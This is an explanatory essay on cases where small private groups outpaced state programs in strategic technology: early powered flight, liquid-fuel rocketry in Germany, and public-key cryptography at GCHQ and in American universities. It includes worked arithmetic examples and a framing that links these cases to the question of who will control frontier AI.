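# When small private groups outpaced state programs in strategic technologies, and what this implies for frontier AI

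## What counts as outpacing a state program

A strategic technology is one that can change a state's military, intelligence or economic position. Governments have built many of these themselves, including the atomic bomb and the spy satellite. In several fields, however, small groups outside government have reached a working result before a state program did, or for far less money. The best-known cases come from aviation, rocketry, cryptography, genomics, drones and software. Companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems today, and these cases bear on the open question of whether those systems will stay in company hands or pass to states.

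How much the cases show depends on what counts as being ahead. A small private team may have used parts and training that a government paid for. A state agency may have solved the same problem years earlier in secret. Or the team may have been first and then sold the technology to the army.

### Terms

A *state program* is an effort that a government funds and directs towards a stated capability, so a general research grant does not count. A *small private group* is a team outside government with far fewer people and far less money than the state program it competes with. A sizeable company can therefore qualify if it competes with a much larger agency. University researchers on public grants are a borderline case, because the state pays them without telling them what to build.

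A small private group can be first in three ways. It has a *lead in invention* if it is first to have the workable idea, a *lead in demonstration* if it is first to show the idea working, and a *lead in scale* if it is first to produce or use the technology in quantity. Different people often hold these leads. Military and economic power mostly comes with scale, since a single working aircraft doesn't change any state's military or economic position.

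Private success may also rest on *upstream public funding*, meaning earlier government money for the research, people or components behind it. A *hidden lead* is a capability that a state already has but keeps secret, so that outsiders only seem to be first. *Absorption* occurs when a state takes in a private lead by hiring the people, buying the product, contracting the firm or seizing control. Its most extreme form is *nationalization*, in which a state takes ownership or direct command of a private company or its key assets. *Capital intensity* is how much money the next step in a technology requires before it yields a result, which can range from what a bicycle shop can afford to what a factory costs.

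*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Each model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by running huge amounts of calculation over data. *Compute* is the amount of computing hardware, or of calculation done on it, used to train and run a model. Frontier AI is capital-intensive in large part because compute requires expensive chips, buildings and electricity. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, which makes a lead harder to keep.

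### Langley's Aerodrome and the Wright Flyer

The first powered aeroplane is a good test case for these terms. Both sides left detailed accounts, and the private group succeeded only nine days after the state program's last failure.

In May 1896 Samuel Langley, an astronomer and the head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched an unmanned, steam-driven model with a 14-foot wingspan over the Potomac River, and it stayed up for about a minute and a half. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* (2013), as war with Spain approached, the War Department took an interest in a machine that could scout or bomb enemy positions, and it gave Langley $50,000 to build one that could carry a man. He called it the Great Aerodrome. When the Army's money ran out, he turned to the Smithsonian's internal funds, and *Rebuilding a Reputation*, a history of the affair, puts his total spending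 at $73,000. Launius (2001), in *The Wright Brothers, Government Support for Aeronautical Research*, gives $100,000 from the War Department alone, but the Army board that paid Langley recorded just two allotments of $25,000.

This was a state program by the definition above, though a modest one. Grinder and Cooper (2017), in *Winning Without Subsidies*, list its staff in late 1900 as chief engineer Charles Manly, seven machinists and three carpenters. The monthly payroll was $800, not counting Manly's salary.

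Orville and Wilbur Wright ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, and paid for their experiments out of its profits. They spent less than $1,000 in total, a figure that Grinder and Cooper take from David McCullough's biography. That would have covered Langley's payroll for between five and six weeks. The ratio of about seventy to one between Langley's spending and theirs makes the brothers look somewhat more economical than they were, because most of the cost of such a machine was mechanical labour, which they did themselves, unpaid, over several years.

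The Wrights also built on earlier work. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they recall studying Langley's book on aerodynamics and several Smithsonian pamphlets. They came to distrust the numbers but thought the reading had saved them from hopeless lines of work. Tom Crouch, a Smithsonian curator, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Langley's models and reputation also helped persuade them that flight was possible. Some public funding therefore helped them indirectly, through published research and Langley's example, but no public money paid for the aeroplane itself.

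Langley was far ahead on engines. Manly rebuilt an unsuccessful design by a New York contractor into a petrol engine of 52 horsepower, which Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* calls a remarkable achievement. The Wrights asked car and motor firms for a light engine but found nothing suitable, so they and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built one in their own shop. It gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and 12 after a minute. Linda Hall Library's *Langley's Aerodome* puts the Aerodrome's weight at 750 pounds with its pilot, and the brothers allowed 750 to 800 pounds for their aircraft. Langley had more than four times the power for about the same weight.

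Langley's Aerodrome still failed both times it was launched with Manly aboard. On 7 October 1903, a catapult on the roof of a houseboat launched it nose first into the Potomac. On 8 December, the rear wings and tail collapsed during the launch. The aircraft pitched up to vertical and fell on its back in icy water, trapping Manly until he tore himself out of his jacket.

Langley's team blamed the launching gear both times. Crouch mainly blames the weak structure, whose principal wing spar was about as thick as a broom handle. Langley had enlarged a 14-foot model to a wingspan of about 50 feet, but an enlarged copy is not as strong relative to its weight. If every dimension grows by the same factor, weight grows with the cube of that factor and wing area only with its square, so each square foot of wing has to bear more. Langley's research had also led him to focus on power. Peter Jakab, another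 Smithsonian curator, explains in Air & Space's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* that Langley believed a machine would need less power the faster it flew, a mistake that came from measuring over too narrow a range of speeds.

### Why control and cheap tests beat horsepower

The Wrights began with balance and steering. In 1901 Wilbur divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. He thought experimenters had already largely solved the first two, citing an 8,000-pound machine that lifted itself in 1893 but crashed because its operators could not balance it. Once someone solved balance, he wrote, the age of flying machines would have arrived, "for all other difficulties are of minor importance." He made this forecast two years before his first powered flight, so it is better evidence than an explanation given after he had succeeded.

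An aeroplane can pitch its nose up and down, roll from side to side and swing left or right, and the pilot has to control all three motions at once. The brothers used a movable surface in front for pitch. For roll, they ran wires that twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. In 1901 the steeper wing also met more resistance, slowed down and sank, and the glider turned the opposite way from the one they expected. A fixed vertical fin at the back made this worse. They solved the problem with a movable rear rudder that worked together with the twist of the wings. Culick, an engineer who has analysed their work, regards this three-axis control as their greatest technical achievement.

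Langley came close to part of the same idea. In April 1900, after watching buzzards in Jamaica, he wrote to Manly that a flying machine might steer by changing the angle of its wings, and asked him to prepare a test. Manly never did, because the state program's target was to get a man into the air by any means, and the heavy pressure to meet it left no room to try a better control system first.

Cheap testing mattered because the published data were wrong, and the Wrights found this out without wrecking an expensive machine. Their 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, and they expected it to carry itself and a man, 240 pounds together, in a wind of 17 miles an hour. The accepted method was to take 0.005 times the square of the wind speed as the pressure in pounds on each square foot of a flat plate facing the wind. One then multiplied by 0.545, the fraction that the German glider pioneer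 Otto Lilienthal had given for a curved wing tilted at three degrees, and by the area:

0.005 × 17² × 0.545 × 308 ≈ 243 pounds

At that angle the real glider could not lift even its own 100 pounds. Wilbur provisionally concluded that their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, that the 0.005 was at least 20 per cent too large, and that Lilienthal's fraction was nearly 50 per cent too large. Dividing 243 pounds by 1.15 squared, by 1.2 and by 1.5 leaves about 102 pounds. He thought setting one wing above the other reduced the lift a little further, which would account for the rest of the shortfall.

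That autumn the brothers made a wind tunnel from a wooden box with a fan at one end and mounted miniature wings inside, as Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* describes. By 7 December 1901 they had tabulated results for nearly fifty wing shapes, each at nineteen angles. The glider they designed from the tables made nearly 1,000 flights in September and October 1902, some in winds of 36 miles an hour, before they turned to an engine. Centennial of Flight's *The Wright Story* calls the glider the first fully controllable aircraft.

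Each glide required little more of the Wrights than the walk back up the hill. It also gave them practice, which they thought earlier experimenters had badly lacked. They estimated that Lilienthal, who died after a gliding accident in 1896, had spent about five hours in the air in five years. Langley's full-size machine had only two trials, and each required a houseboat, a tug and a crew. After the October crash he needed two months to try again. When Wilbur stalled the powered Flyer on 14 December 1903 and broke several parts, the brothers had it ready again in two days.

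On 17 December 1903, the Wright brothers made four flights at Kill Devil Hills in North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

The order in which inventors tackled the problems of flight explains these results better than the source of their money does. Hiram Maxim, a private inventor who like Langley put power first, gave up after spending $100,000. The French government paid for Clément Ader's machine, which also failed. The evidence is incomplete, because the Aerodrome broke before it was ever in free flight and nobody learned whether Manly could have controlled it. Jakab thinks its controls were inadequate in any case.

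### A lead that lasted a few years

The Wrights were ahead in demonstration, though the Smithsonian disputed this for decades. In 1914 their rival Glenn Curtiss, who wanted to defeat their patents, rebuilt Langley's Aerodrome with new bracing, floats and eventually a new engine, and got it to make short hops off a lake. The Smithsonian then displayed the machine as the first aeroplane "capable" of flight, and did not withdraw the claim until 1942. But a demonstration has to use the machine as it stood at the time. Major Montgomery Macomb, the Army's observer at both of Langley's trials, reported in January 1904, twenty days after the Wrights flew, that Langley's claim to a man-carrying machine lacked the proof that only actual flight could give. He added that a useful machine on Langley's lines would probably take years more.

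The Wright brothers did not yet have a useful machine after their first flight. The Flyer sometimes tipped over sideways in turns, and they did not fully fix this until the end of September 1905. They spent the next two years building new machines and looking for buyers. Bradsher's *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* describes the contract the Army signed in early 1908, which required an aeroplane that could carry two people at 36 miles an hour, hold fuel for 125 miles and stay up for an hour. During the trials that September, a propeller cracked and the machine crashed, killing Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the Army's first aviation casualty. The brothers returned at the end of June 1909, and Orville flew the remaining tests successfully in late July. The contract price was $25,000, half the Army's grant to Langley, plus a bonus for speed. The Army thus acquired the invention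 by ordinary purchase, more than five and a half years after the first flight.

By then the United States was already behind in scale. In his report for fiscal year 1909, the Army's Chief Signal Officer, James Allen, wrote that every first-class power except the United States was systematically building an air fleet, with Germany and France in the lead. The US government had almost no aircraft, although an American private firm held the record for a flight with a passenger, which Orville had set on 27 July 1909 at just under an hour and thirteen minutes.

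The gap widened quickly. Launius counts 23 American aircraft among the roughly 1,400 military aircraft in the world in 1914. The United States ranked fourteenth in funding for military aviation, behind Bulgaria and Greece. Britain had set up an advisory committee on aeronautics in 1909, and Göttingen in Germany was becoming a centre for the theory of flight. The US government did not found a comparable body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, until 1915. Launius attributes part of the delay to Langley's failure, which for years gave senators a reason to refuse funding for any aircraft.

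The figures for 1914 are hard to dispute, though one might discount Launius's wider claim that large advances in aerospace nearly always need public spending, because he was a NASA historian and his lecture argued for such spending. In 1903 a bicycle shop could afford to develop a flying machine, but within about a decade staying ahead took laboratories, factories and orders for hundreds of aircraft. Private money also helped in Europe, where wealthy individuals paid for research in France and a public subscription in Germany raised $1.7 million. The states that pulled ahead combined such money with their own and then bought aircraft in quantity.

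There is no sign that the government was secretly ahead of the Wrights, though it might have been. The War Department had meant to keep Langley's project secret. If it had succeeded and he had flown in 1902, the Wrights could have gone to Kitty Hawk the next year believing that they were first. The example is weak because Langley's project was small. A government could have committed more than a dozen men and $50,000, so the Wrights' success is little evidence of what happens when a state tries hard.

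A collection of such cases cannot show how likely a small group is to win, because people remember the Wrights and have mostly forgotten the private experimenters who failed. Each case can still show what kind of lead the group had, how long it lasted, who funded the group, and how serious the competing state effort was.

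## Amateur rocket societies and the German army, 1927–1945

Private groups were also first in liquid-fuel rocketry. The US Army took more than five years to buy an aeroplane from the Wrights, but the German army moved into rocketry while the amateurs were still flying their first rockets. It hired the best amateurs and barred the rest from working in the field.

### Why liquid fuel mattered

A rocket moves by throwing gas backwards. Leaving out gravity and air resistance, its top speed depends on how fast the gas leaves and how much of the rocket's weight is propellant:

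final speed = exhaust speed × ln(weight at take-off ÷ weight when empty)

A rocket has to be 63 per cent propellant at take-off to reach the speed of its own exhaust, and 86 per cent to reach twice that speed. A faster exhaust therefore saves a great deal of weight, but gunpowder's exhaust is slow. In 1923 Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking teacher from Romania, calculated that liquid propellants could release far more energy than gunpowder, enough in principle to carry people to the Moon. Most experimenters used liquid oxygen with petrol or alcohol.

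Liquid-fuel rockets were hard to build. The propellants have to enter the combustion chamber against the pressure of the burning gas, which takes either heavy pressurised tanks or pumps with their own engine. The flame melts the chamber walls unless something cools them. A large rocket also needs active steering, because fins do little to keep it upright in the first seconds, when it is moving slowly.

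Robert Goddard, a physics professor at Clark University in Massachusetts, was the first to launch a liquid-fuel rocket. Clark University's *March 16, 1926* dates the start of his work on liquid fuel to 1921. His diary, quoted in This Day in Aviation's *16 March 1926*, records that the rocket rose 41 feet and travelled 184 feet in 2.5 seconds, after half the nozzle had burned off. According to *2 seconds that changed the world* (2026), one of his best ideas was to cool the chamber with the very cold oxygen flowing from the tank.

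Goddard paid for his first experiments himself. In 1917 the Smithsonian gave him what NASA describes as an unheard-of $5,000 over five years, and his university also helped. No government had asked him for a liquid-fuel rocket, and none was building one. But Goddard kept his results to himself, and Winter (1983) concludes in *Prelude to the Space Age*, a history of the rocket societies, that his technical influence was therefore minimal.

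### The Society for Space Travel

In July 1927 about ten people met in a tavern in Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland) and founded the Verein für Raumschiffahrt (VfR), or Society for Space Travel. It had 500 members within a year and more than 1,000 by about the end of 1929, roughly a fifth of them engineers. At first it mainly published a journal. When it dropped the journal to pay for experiments, it lost over 600 members, most of whom lived too far from Berlin to see a rocket fired.

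The experiments took place at an abandoned army garrison in the north of Berlin, which the city leased to the society in September 1930 for about $4 a year. Rudolf Nebel, a former fighter pilot who had sold kitchen gadgets, ran the site and named it the Raketenflugplatz, or rocket airfield. Hugo Hückel, who owned an aluminium factory, promised 500 marks a month. Nebel persuaded firms to donate most of what else the society needed. He once got a director of the engineering firm Siemens to give him welding wire, then traded it to a workshop for a welder's labour. Some fifteen unemployed craftsmen lived on the site rent-free. Several drew small government unemployment stipends, so public money supported the VfR indirectly, although no official was funding rocket work.

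In July 1930 the group's first engine produced about 15 pounds of thrust for 90 seconds in front of government witnesses. The first flight happened by accident on 10 May 1931, when a rocket broke loose from its test stand and rose 60 feet. By 1932 improved versions were reaching nearly 5,000 feet. Willy Ley, a founder of the society, counted 87 flights and more than 270 engine tests by May 1932.

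The army was well behind. It had hired an industrial gas company to build a small engine, which produced 60 pounds of thrust but weighed 400 pounds with its tanks. Dornberger (1963), who later ran the army's program, recalls in his memoir *The German V-2* that a superior concluded in 1931 that no liquid-fuel rocket could ever lift itself. The VfR and Johannes Winkler, a former president of the society whom Hückel also funded, flew liquid-fuel rockets that year. They led the army in demonstrated flight, though the army's effort was only about a year old.

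The VfR's lead was shaky. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen 2005), a study of the German rocket engineers, calls much of the group's work amateurish. The VfR seldom recorded pressures or fuel flow, and it put off work on steering until its engines worked. After a rocket came down on a police building in October 1931, the police limited rockets to 11 pounds, including fuel, unless the group had a special permit. The Depression did more damage, as Hückel and other donors withdrew in 1932 and membership fell below 300.

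### How the army took over

In 1929 Colonel Karl Becker, an engineer in charge of ballistics at the army's weapons office, ordered a survey of rocketry. Rockets appealed to the army partly because the Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's artillery but did not mention them, although Winter and Petersen both put more weight on the army's general push to rearm. In 1930 Becker secretly gave 5,000 marks towards a rocket that Oberth had begun as publicity for a film. The project failed, and Nebel, Oberth's former assistant, talked openly about where the money came from.

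In spring 1932 Becker visited the Raketenflugplatz in civilian clothes with two of his officers, including Captain Walter Dornberger. They wanted measurements of thrust and fuel consumption, which the group could not supply. Becker agreed instead to pay 1,360 marks for a successful launch at Kummersdorf, an army proving ground south of Berlin. Nebel brought a 12-foot rocket with about 130 pounds of thrust, along with two of his best people, Klaus Riedel and a student named Wernher von Braun.

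The rocket veered off course and crashed. Winter follows Dornberger's recollection that this happened in August, after the rocket had climbed only about a hundred feet. Petersen writes that it climbed higher, though less than half a mile, and dates the launch to June. June is more likely because the army's report is dated 23 June. In that report, the army admitted that the engine had run well for many seconds, but ruled out working with Nebel because he made claims he must have known to be false.

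Becker would still pay for rocket work if it was secret and done on army property. Nebel refused those terms, but von Braun accepted them. Late in 1932, at age 20, he began research at Kummersdorf on a stipend of 300 marks a month. The research also counted towards a doctorate at the University of Berlin. He later wrote that only the army had the money and facilities to make space travel possible. The army gained von Braun from the VfR but no useful hardware. Michael Neufeld, the leading historian of the program, told HistoryNet that von Braun was indispensable because few talented engineers can also manage a large organisation.

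The army's first attempts went no better than the amateurs'. On December 24, 1932, the Kummersdorf team tried to light a 600-pound-thrust engine with a torch on a long stick and destroyed the test stand. Repairs took three months. The rebuilt stand had instruments for pressure, temperature, fuel flow and thrust, so the team could learn from its failures in a way the VfR rarely could.

Becker disliked the amateurs' publicity but had no legal means of stopping it until Hitler came to power in January 1933. Siebeneichner's *Die „Narren von Tegel“* (2017) describes the amateurs' research and public shows at the Raketenflugplatz as going hand in hand, and the shows brought in donors. By the end of 1934, according to Petersen, the army had either hired the leading people in the private groups or forced nearly all the groups to close. It denounced Nebel to the Gestapo for breaking secrecy. A court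 sentenced Friedrich Sander, a fireworks maker who had sold rockets to Italy, to four years in prison. Magazines about space travel kept appearing despite the ban, and Winter thinks the censors cared only about military rockets.

### From Kummersdorf to Peenemünde

In December 1934 von Braun's team launched two test rockets, which Dornberger says reached a height of about a mile and a half. The air force then offered five million marks for a joint research station. Becker did not want to be outdone by a younger service and promised six million. Von Braun remembered that his yearly budget until then had never exceeded 80,000 marks. Winter puts the army's first allotment at more than twice that, the equivalent of $50,000 a year, perhaps because his figure also covers powder rockets.

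The services chose Peenemünde, a fishing village on the Baltic where rockets could fly out over the sea, and the army moved in during May 1937. Dornberger had already decided what to build there. The longest-range gun of the First World War had fired 22 pounds of explosive 78 miles. He wanted a rocket that would carry a hundred times as much explosive twice as far and still fit through a railway tunnel. That required 55,000 pounds of thrust, but the team's best engine produced 3,300. The rocket, later called the V-2, failed on its first launch in June 1942. The third one, launched on 3 October, flew about 125 miles, reached a top speed of nearly 3,500 miles an hour and left the atmosphere.

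| | People | Money | Largest engine fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| VfR in Berlin, 1930–33 | about 15 resident craftsmen, plus volunteers | 500 marks a month from its main donor, plus gifts | 440 lb thrust (the group also built a 1,650 lb engine but never fired it) |
| Army at Kummersdorf, 1932–36 | 4, later 78 | up to 80,000 marks a year | 3,300 lb thrust |
| Army at Peenemünde, 1937–45 | 300, later about 17,000 | 300 million marks in all | 55,000 lb thrust |

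The Peenemünde figures come from Dornberger. Spending 300 million marks over eight years averages 37.5 million a year, more than 450 times the Kummersdorf maximum, for an engine about 17 times as powerful. Some of the extra money went to building the base, including its wind tunnel and oxygen plants, and some went to the work on steering that the amateurs had put off.

Mass production of the V-2 depended on forced labour. Concentration-camp prisoners assembled the missiles in an underground factory called Dora-Mittelbau, which produced its first in January 1944. Petersen estimates that as many as 20,000 prisoners of the camp complex died, including those the SS sent to death camps as unfit for work and about 1,500 killed by British bombs in April 1945. Physics Today's *Von Braun*, a review of Neufeld's biography, reports that more labourers died building the V-2 than civilians died in its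 attacks. Dornberger mentions the underground factory in his memoir but leaves out the prisoners.

Germany's lead in scale did not change the war. Dornberger blamed Hitler for backing the rocket too late. A historian interviewed by the National WWII Museum argues that the rocket came too early, because a ballistic missile needed nuclear warheads and much better guidance to be worth its cost. The historian also argues that Germany would have done better to build ordinary aircraft.

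### Cost or prohibition

The army may have overtaken the amateurs because engines became too expensive for them, or because it banned its rivals and kept what it learned secret. The order of events in Berlin supports the first explanation. Before Hitler took office, the VfR had already lost its main donors and von Braun had left to work for the army at Kummersdorf.

Nebel found one more sponsor in January 1933, when the city of Magdeburg and local businesses pledged 25,000 marks for a rocket that would carry a man that June. The flight was meant partly to test a theory that people live on the inside of a hollow earth. The group built only a smaller, unmanned rocket, which after several failures flew about 1,000 feet, almost horizontally. The city paid 3,200 marks. The VfR expelled Nebel over the affair and fell apart that winter, and in 1934 the Raketenflugplatz lost its lease over a water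 bill of 1,600 marks. The group was failing even without pressure from the army, which would probably have ended it anyway.

Goddard is a useful comparison because nobody banned his work. The Guggenheim family funded him and a handful of assistants in New Mexico through the 1930s. In January 1936 an American science newsletter reported that one of his rockets had reached 7,500 feet, about as high as the German army's had gone in 1934. Private work could thus keep up with the state while both were building small rockets, but Goddard fell far behind once the German army began spending millions.

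Secrecy misled people about what the next step would cost. In 1941 Oberth, who knew nothing of Peenemünde, proposed a rocket with a range of 200 miles and asked for $10,000 to develop it. By then the army was secretly ahead of him, but telling him so would not have supplied the rest of the money the rocket required.

Prohibition affected companies more than amateurs. Dornberger says that the army built its own rockets because no competent firm was interested and because it wanted secrecy. Yet when the aircraft makers Junkers and Heinkel joined the work on rocket engines for aeroplanes in 1935, the army and air force let only ten of the companies' employees see it. Von Braun argued that firms should not profit from what the state had paid to develop. In the United States, four members of the American Rocket Society founded Reaction Motors, which became a major engine maker. A German firm might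 have done the same with army contracts. Private companies, including SpaceX, eventually built large rockets of their own.

A state could absorb amateurs without banning anyone, as the United States did with a student group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Frank Malina, a graduate student, began testing small engines in 1936 with two local enthusiasts, Jack Parsons and Edward Forman, largely at their own expense. In 1939 the US Army Air Corps began paying for rockets to help heavy aircraft take off. By 1944 the project had become the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech ran with army money.

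The Soviet case is weaker evidence of a private lead. Enthusiasts formed the Group for the Study of Reaction Motion (GIRD) in 1931 with support from a state-backed civil-defence society, and in 1933 they flew the first Soviet rocket to use a liquid propellant. But the Red Army's Gas Dynamics Laboratory had already opened a liquid-fuel department in May 1929. The government merged the two groups in 1933, and one of GIRD's leaders, Sergei Korolev, later designed the rocket that launched the first satellite.

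## Public-key cryptography inside and outside government, 1969–1978

As far as anyone knows, the Wright brothers and the Berlin rocket amateurs were ahead of their governments. In the 1970s, American academics found a way for strangers to exchange secret messages, and they appeared to have been ahead too until December 1997. That month, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, disclosed that three of its staff had secretly found the main methods first.

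### How strangers can share a secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a key, a secret number or setting for scrambling and unscrambling the text. They had to send it by courier, registered mail or another secure channel. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) explained why this would not work for large computer networks. A network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so 1,000 users need 499,500 keys for every pair to talk privately. Businesses also often deal with strangers and can't wait for a courier before the first conversation.

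Martin Hellman, an engineering professor at Stanford University, and his graduate student Whitfield Diffie got around this with a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. It uses remainders, where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6 and Bob secretly picks 15.

- Alice sends Bob 5⁶ mod 23 = 8.
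- Bob sends Alice 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19.
- Alice calculates 19⁶ mod 23 = 2.
- Bob calculates 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

They get the same answer because each has raised 5 to the power 6 × 15, and they can now use 2 as the key to an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 but neither secret number. She could try every possibility with numbers this small, but for numbers 200 binary digits long, Diffie and Hellman estimated that she would need about 10³⁰ operations by the best method then known, while each calculation would take Alice or Bob at most 400 multiplications. Diffie and Hellman had no proof that a faster method was impossible.

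They also proposed a more powerful system in which each person has two keys, a public one for scrambling messages and a private one for unscrambling them. They described what the keys would have to do but had no practical example. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found one, now known as RSA after their initials.

In RSA, Alice picks two prime numbers, say 61 and 53, and publishes their product, n = 3233, together with an exponent, e = 17. She then works out a private exponent, d, such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120. Here d = 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is one more than 15 × 3120. If Bob wants to send her the number 65, the two of them calculate:

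Bob scrambles: 65¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2790

Alice unscrambles: 2790²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 65

Anyone who can factor 3233 into 61 × 53 can work out the private exponent d. Factoring a product of two primes with a hundred digits each is extremely hard, and the security of RSA depends on that.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman pointed out in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* that the same keys can sign a message. Alice raises 65 to the power of her private exponent and gets 588. Anyone can raise 588 to the power 17 and get 65 back, but only Alice could have produced 588.

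### GCHQ's non-secret encryption

The British work began with the same problem. James Ellis, who worked in the part of GCHQ that protected government communications, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing keys had become a headache for the armed forces by the 1960s. Like all his colleagues, he assumed that secret communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a scheme for private phone calls. The person receiving the call would add noise to the line and could then subtract it because he had made it. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The scheme needed no key because the receiver took part in the scrambling.

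Ellis asked himself in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and within a few minutes he had proved that they could in principle. He set out the idea for his colleagues in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970). His proof relied on three look-up tables, which did not need to be secret. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the second table to scramble the message, and the recipient unscrambles it with the third table and the original random number. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper can't work out the original number from the result.

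Nobody could build such tables. The second would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows and as many columns, according to *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008). GCHQ needed a calculation that worked like the tables. Its chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but could not think of such a calculation, and several studies between 1970 and 1973 failed to find one.

Clifford Cocks solved the problem within about six weeks of joining GCHQ in 1973. He had just left a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says his mentor described the problem one afternoon in purely mathematical terms, and he worked on it in his head at home that evening. He thinks it helped that he did not realise how many people had failed.

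In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November, Cocks (1973) described almost the same method as RSA. The recipient multiplies two primes and sends the product, N, to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power N, rather than to a separately chosen exponent such as 17, and takes the remainder after dividing by N. With the primes 61 and 53, the message 65 becomes 65³²³³ mod 3233 = 1869. The recipient then decrypts separately for each prime, which involves smaller numbers. She finds that the message leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 53 and 4 when divided by 61, so it must be 65, the only number below 3233 with both remainders.

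Cocks's scheme is RSA with e = N. Ellis thought the differences superficial but granted that RSA had practical advantages. A small exponent makes encryption faster, and using the same process to encrypt and decrypt simplifies the equipment.

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, soon devised a different method. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974), dated 21 January, describes a scheme in which the message passes between sender and recipient three times. The sender encrypts it, the recipient encrypts it again, the sender removes the first layer and the recipient removes the second. Williamson later simplified this into the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman published.

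It is less clear who found the Diffie–Hellman exchange first. Cocks dates Williamson's idea to autumn 1974, but Williamson did not write it up until 10 August 1976, after the journal had received Diffie and Hellman's manuscript on 3 June. GCHQ's claim to have preceded RSA rests on a note written more than three years earlier, but its claim to the exchange rests partly on people's memories.

### The academics and their grants

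Ralph Merkle, who by 1977 was a student of Hellman's, independently found a partial solution. In his scheme, if the two users do n units of work, an eavesdropper has to do about n². But the users also have to transmit n possible keys before settling on one. Diffie and Hellman calculated that if the users could send only a million bits, the eavesdropper's task would be about 10,000 times harder than theirs, too small an advantage for most purposes. In Diffie and Hellman's own exchange, each user had to send only one number.

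GCHQ at first underestimated the academics. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that Ellis read an early paper by Diffie and Hellman in July 1976 and concluded that they had little idea how to make the scheme work. Diffie and Hellman published a working key exchange that November, and the MIT group had RSA the following April. GCHQ had taken almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while the academics went from a conference paper to RSA in ten months. Publication probably explains much of the difference, because it let Diffie and Hellman put the problem to anyone, while Ellis could discuss it only with cleared colleagues. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, some 7,000 people wrote to MIT for a copy of the technical report.

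These academics are a borderline case of a small private group, because they received public money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US agency for funding basic research, supported Diffie and Hellman's paper. It also paid for RSA jointly with the Office of Naval Research, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a formerly secret NSA history.

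None of this was a state program for public-key cryptography, and the NSA would have stopped the work if it could. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that the agency had reviewed and approved Rivest's grant application. An NSA historian later complained that the application's wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

### Whether GCHQ was really first, and why it did nothing

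When GCHQ disclosed its work in 1997, outsiders had only its word for the dates, and some questioned the claim. The best supporting evidence is a memo that Bomgardner describes, written by Andrew Arenth of the NSA on 15 October 1976. Arenth credited Williamson with a top-secret 1974 paper that used the same mathematical problem as the Diffie–Hellman exchange. He wrote the memo for the NSA's own files, 21 years before GCHQ claimed anything in public. Williamson's 1974 paper also cites the one Cocks had written two months earlier. The NSA is a close ally of GCHQ and so not a fully independent source, but it had no obvious reason to invent the story in 1976.

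The cryptographer Bruce Schneier reported soon after the disclosure that experts believed it. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), he was more cautious about the NSA's occasional claim that it, too, had public-key cryptography before the academics did. Nobody outside the agency knew whether it had found the idea itself or heard it from the British.

Ellis explains why GCHQ kept the discovery secret. Most scientists gain by publishing, he writes, whereas cryptographers gain most by keeping their opponents ignorant. He declines to discuss any uses of the method and does not explain why GCHQ did nothing with it; his colleagues give those reasons.

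Cocks says that GCHQ seriously considered building the system but decided, correctly in his view, that it would cost too much. The system was meant to save money on delivering keys, but the computers of the time would have needed special hardware to run it and would still have been very slow. GCHQ also worried about authentication, because two people who share no secret can agree on a key without either being sure who the other is.

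Williamson (1976), by contrast, thought the technology was good enough but had "come to doubt the whole theory." In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, he estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce a 1,600-bit key, and he thought special hardware could easily reach the speed of a telegraph. He doubted the theory because he couldn't prove that the method was secure, though he conceded that nobody could prove this for ordinary ciphers either. Diffie and Hellman also lacked a proof of security but published anyway, which let others look for weaknesses. Merkle and Hellman, for instance, published another public-key system in 1978, and Shamir broke it in 1982.

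Schneier argues, less flatteringly, that GCHQ never understood what it had. Soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to talk privately with strangers, so in his view the British did not see their method as a solution to key management and never thought of digital signatures. He is wrong about key management, since Ellis and Cocks both say it was the reason the research began. He may well be right about signatures, because Cocks's account suggests that Ellis learned how to solve the authentication problem from Diffie and Hellman's first paper.

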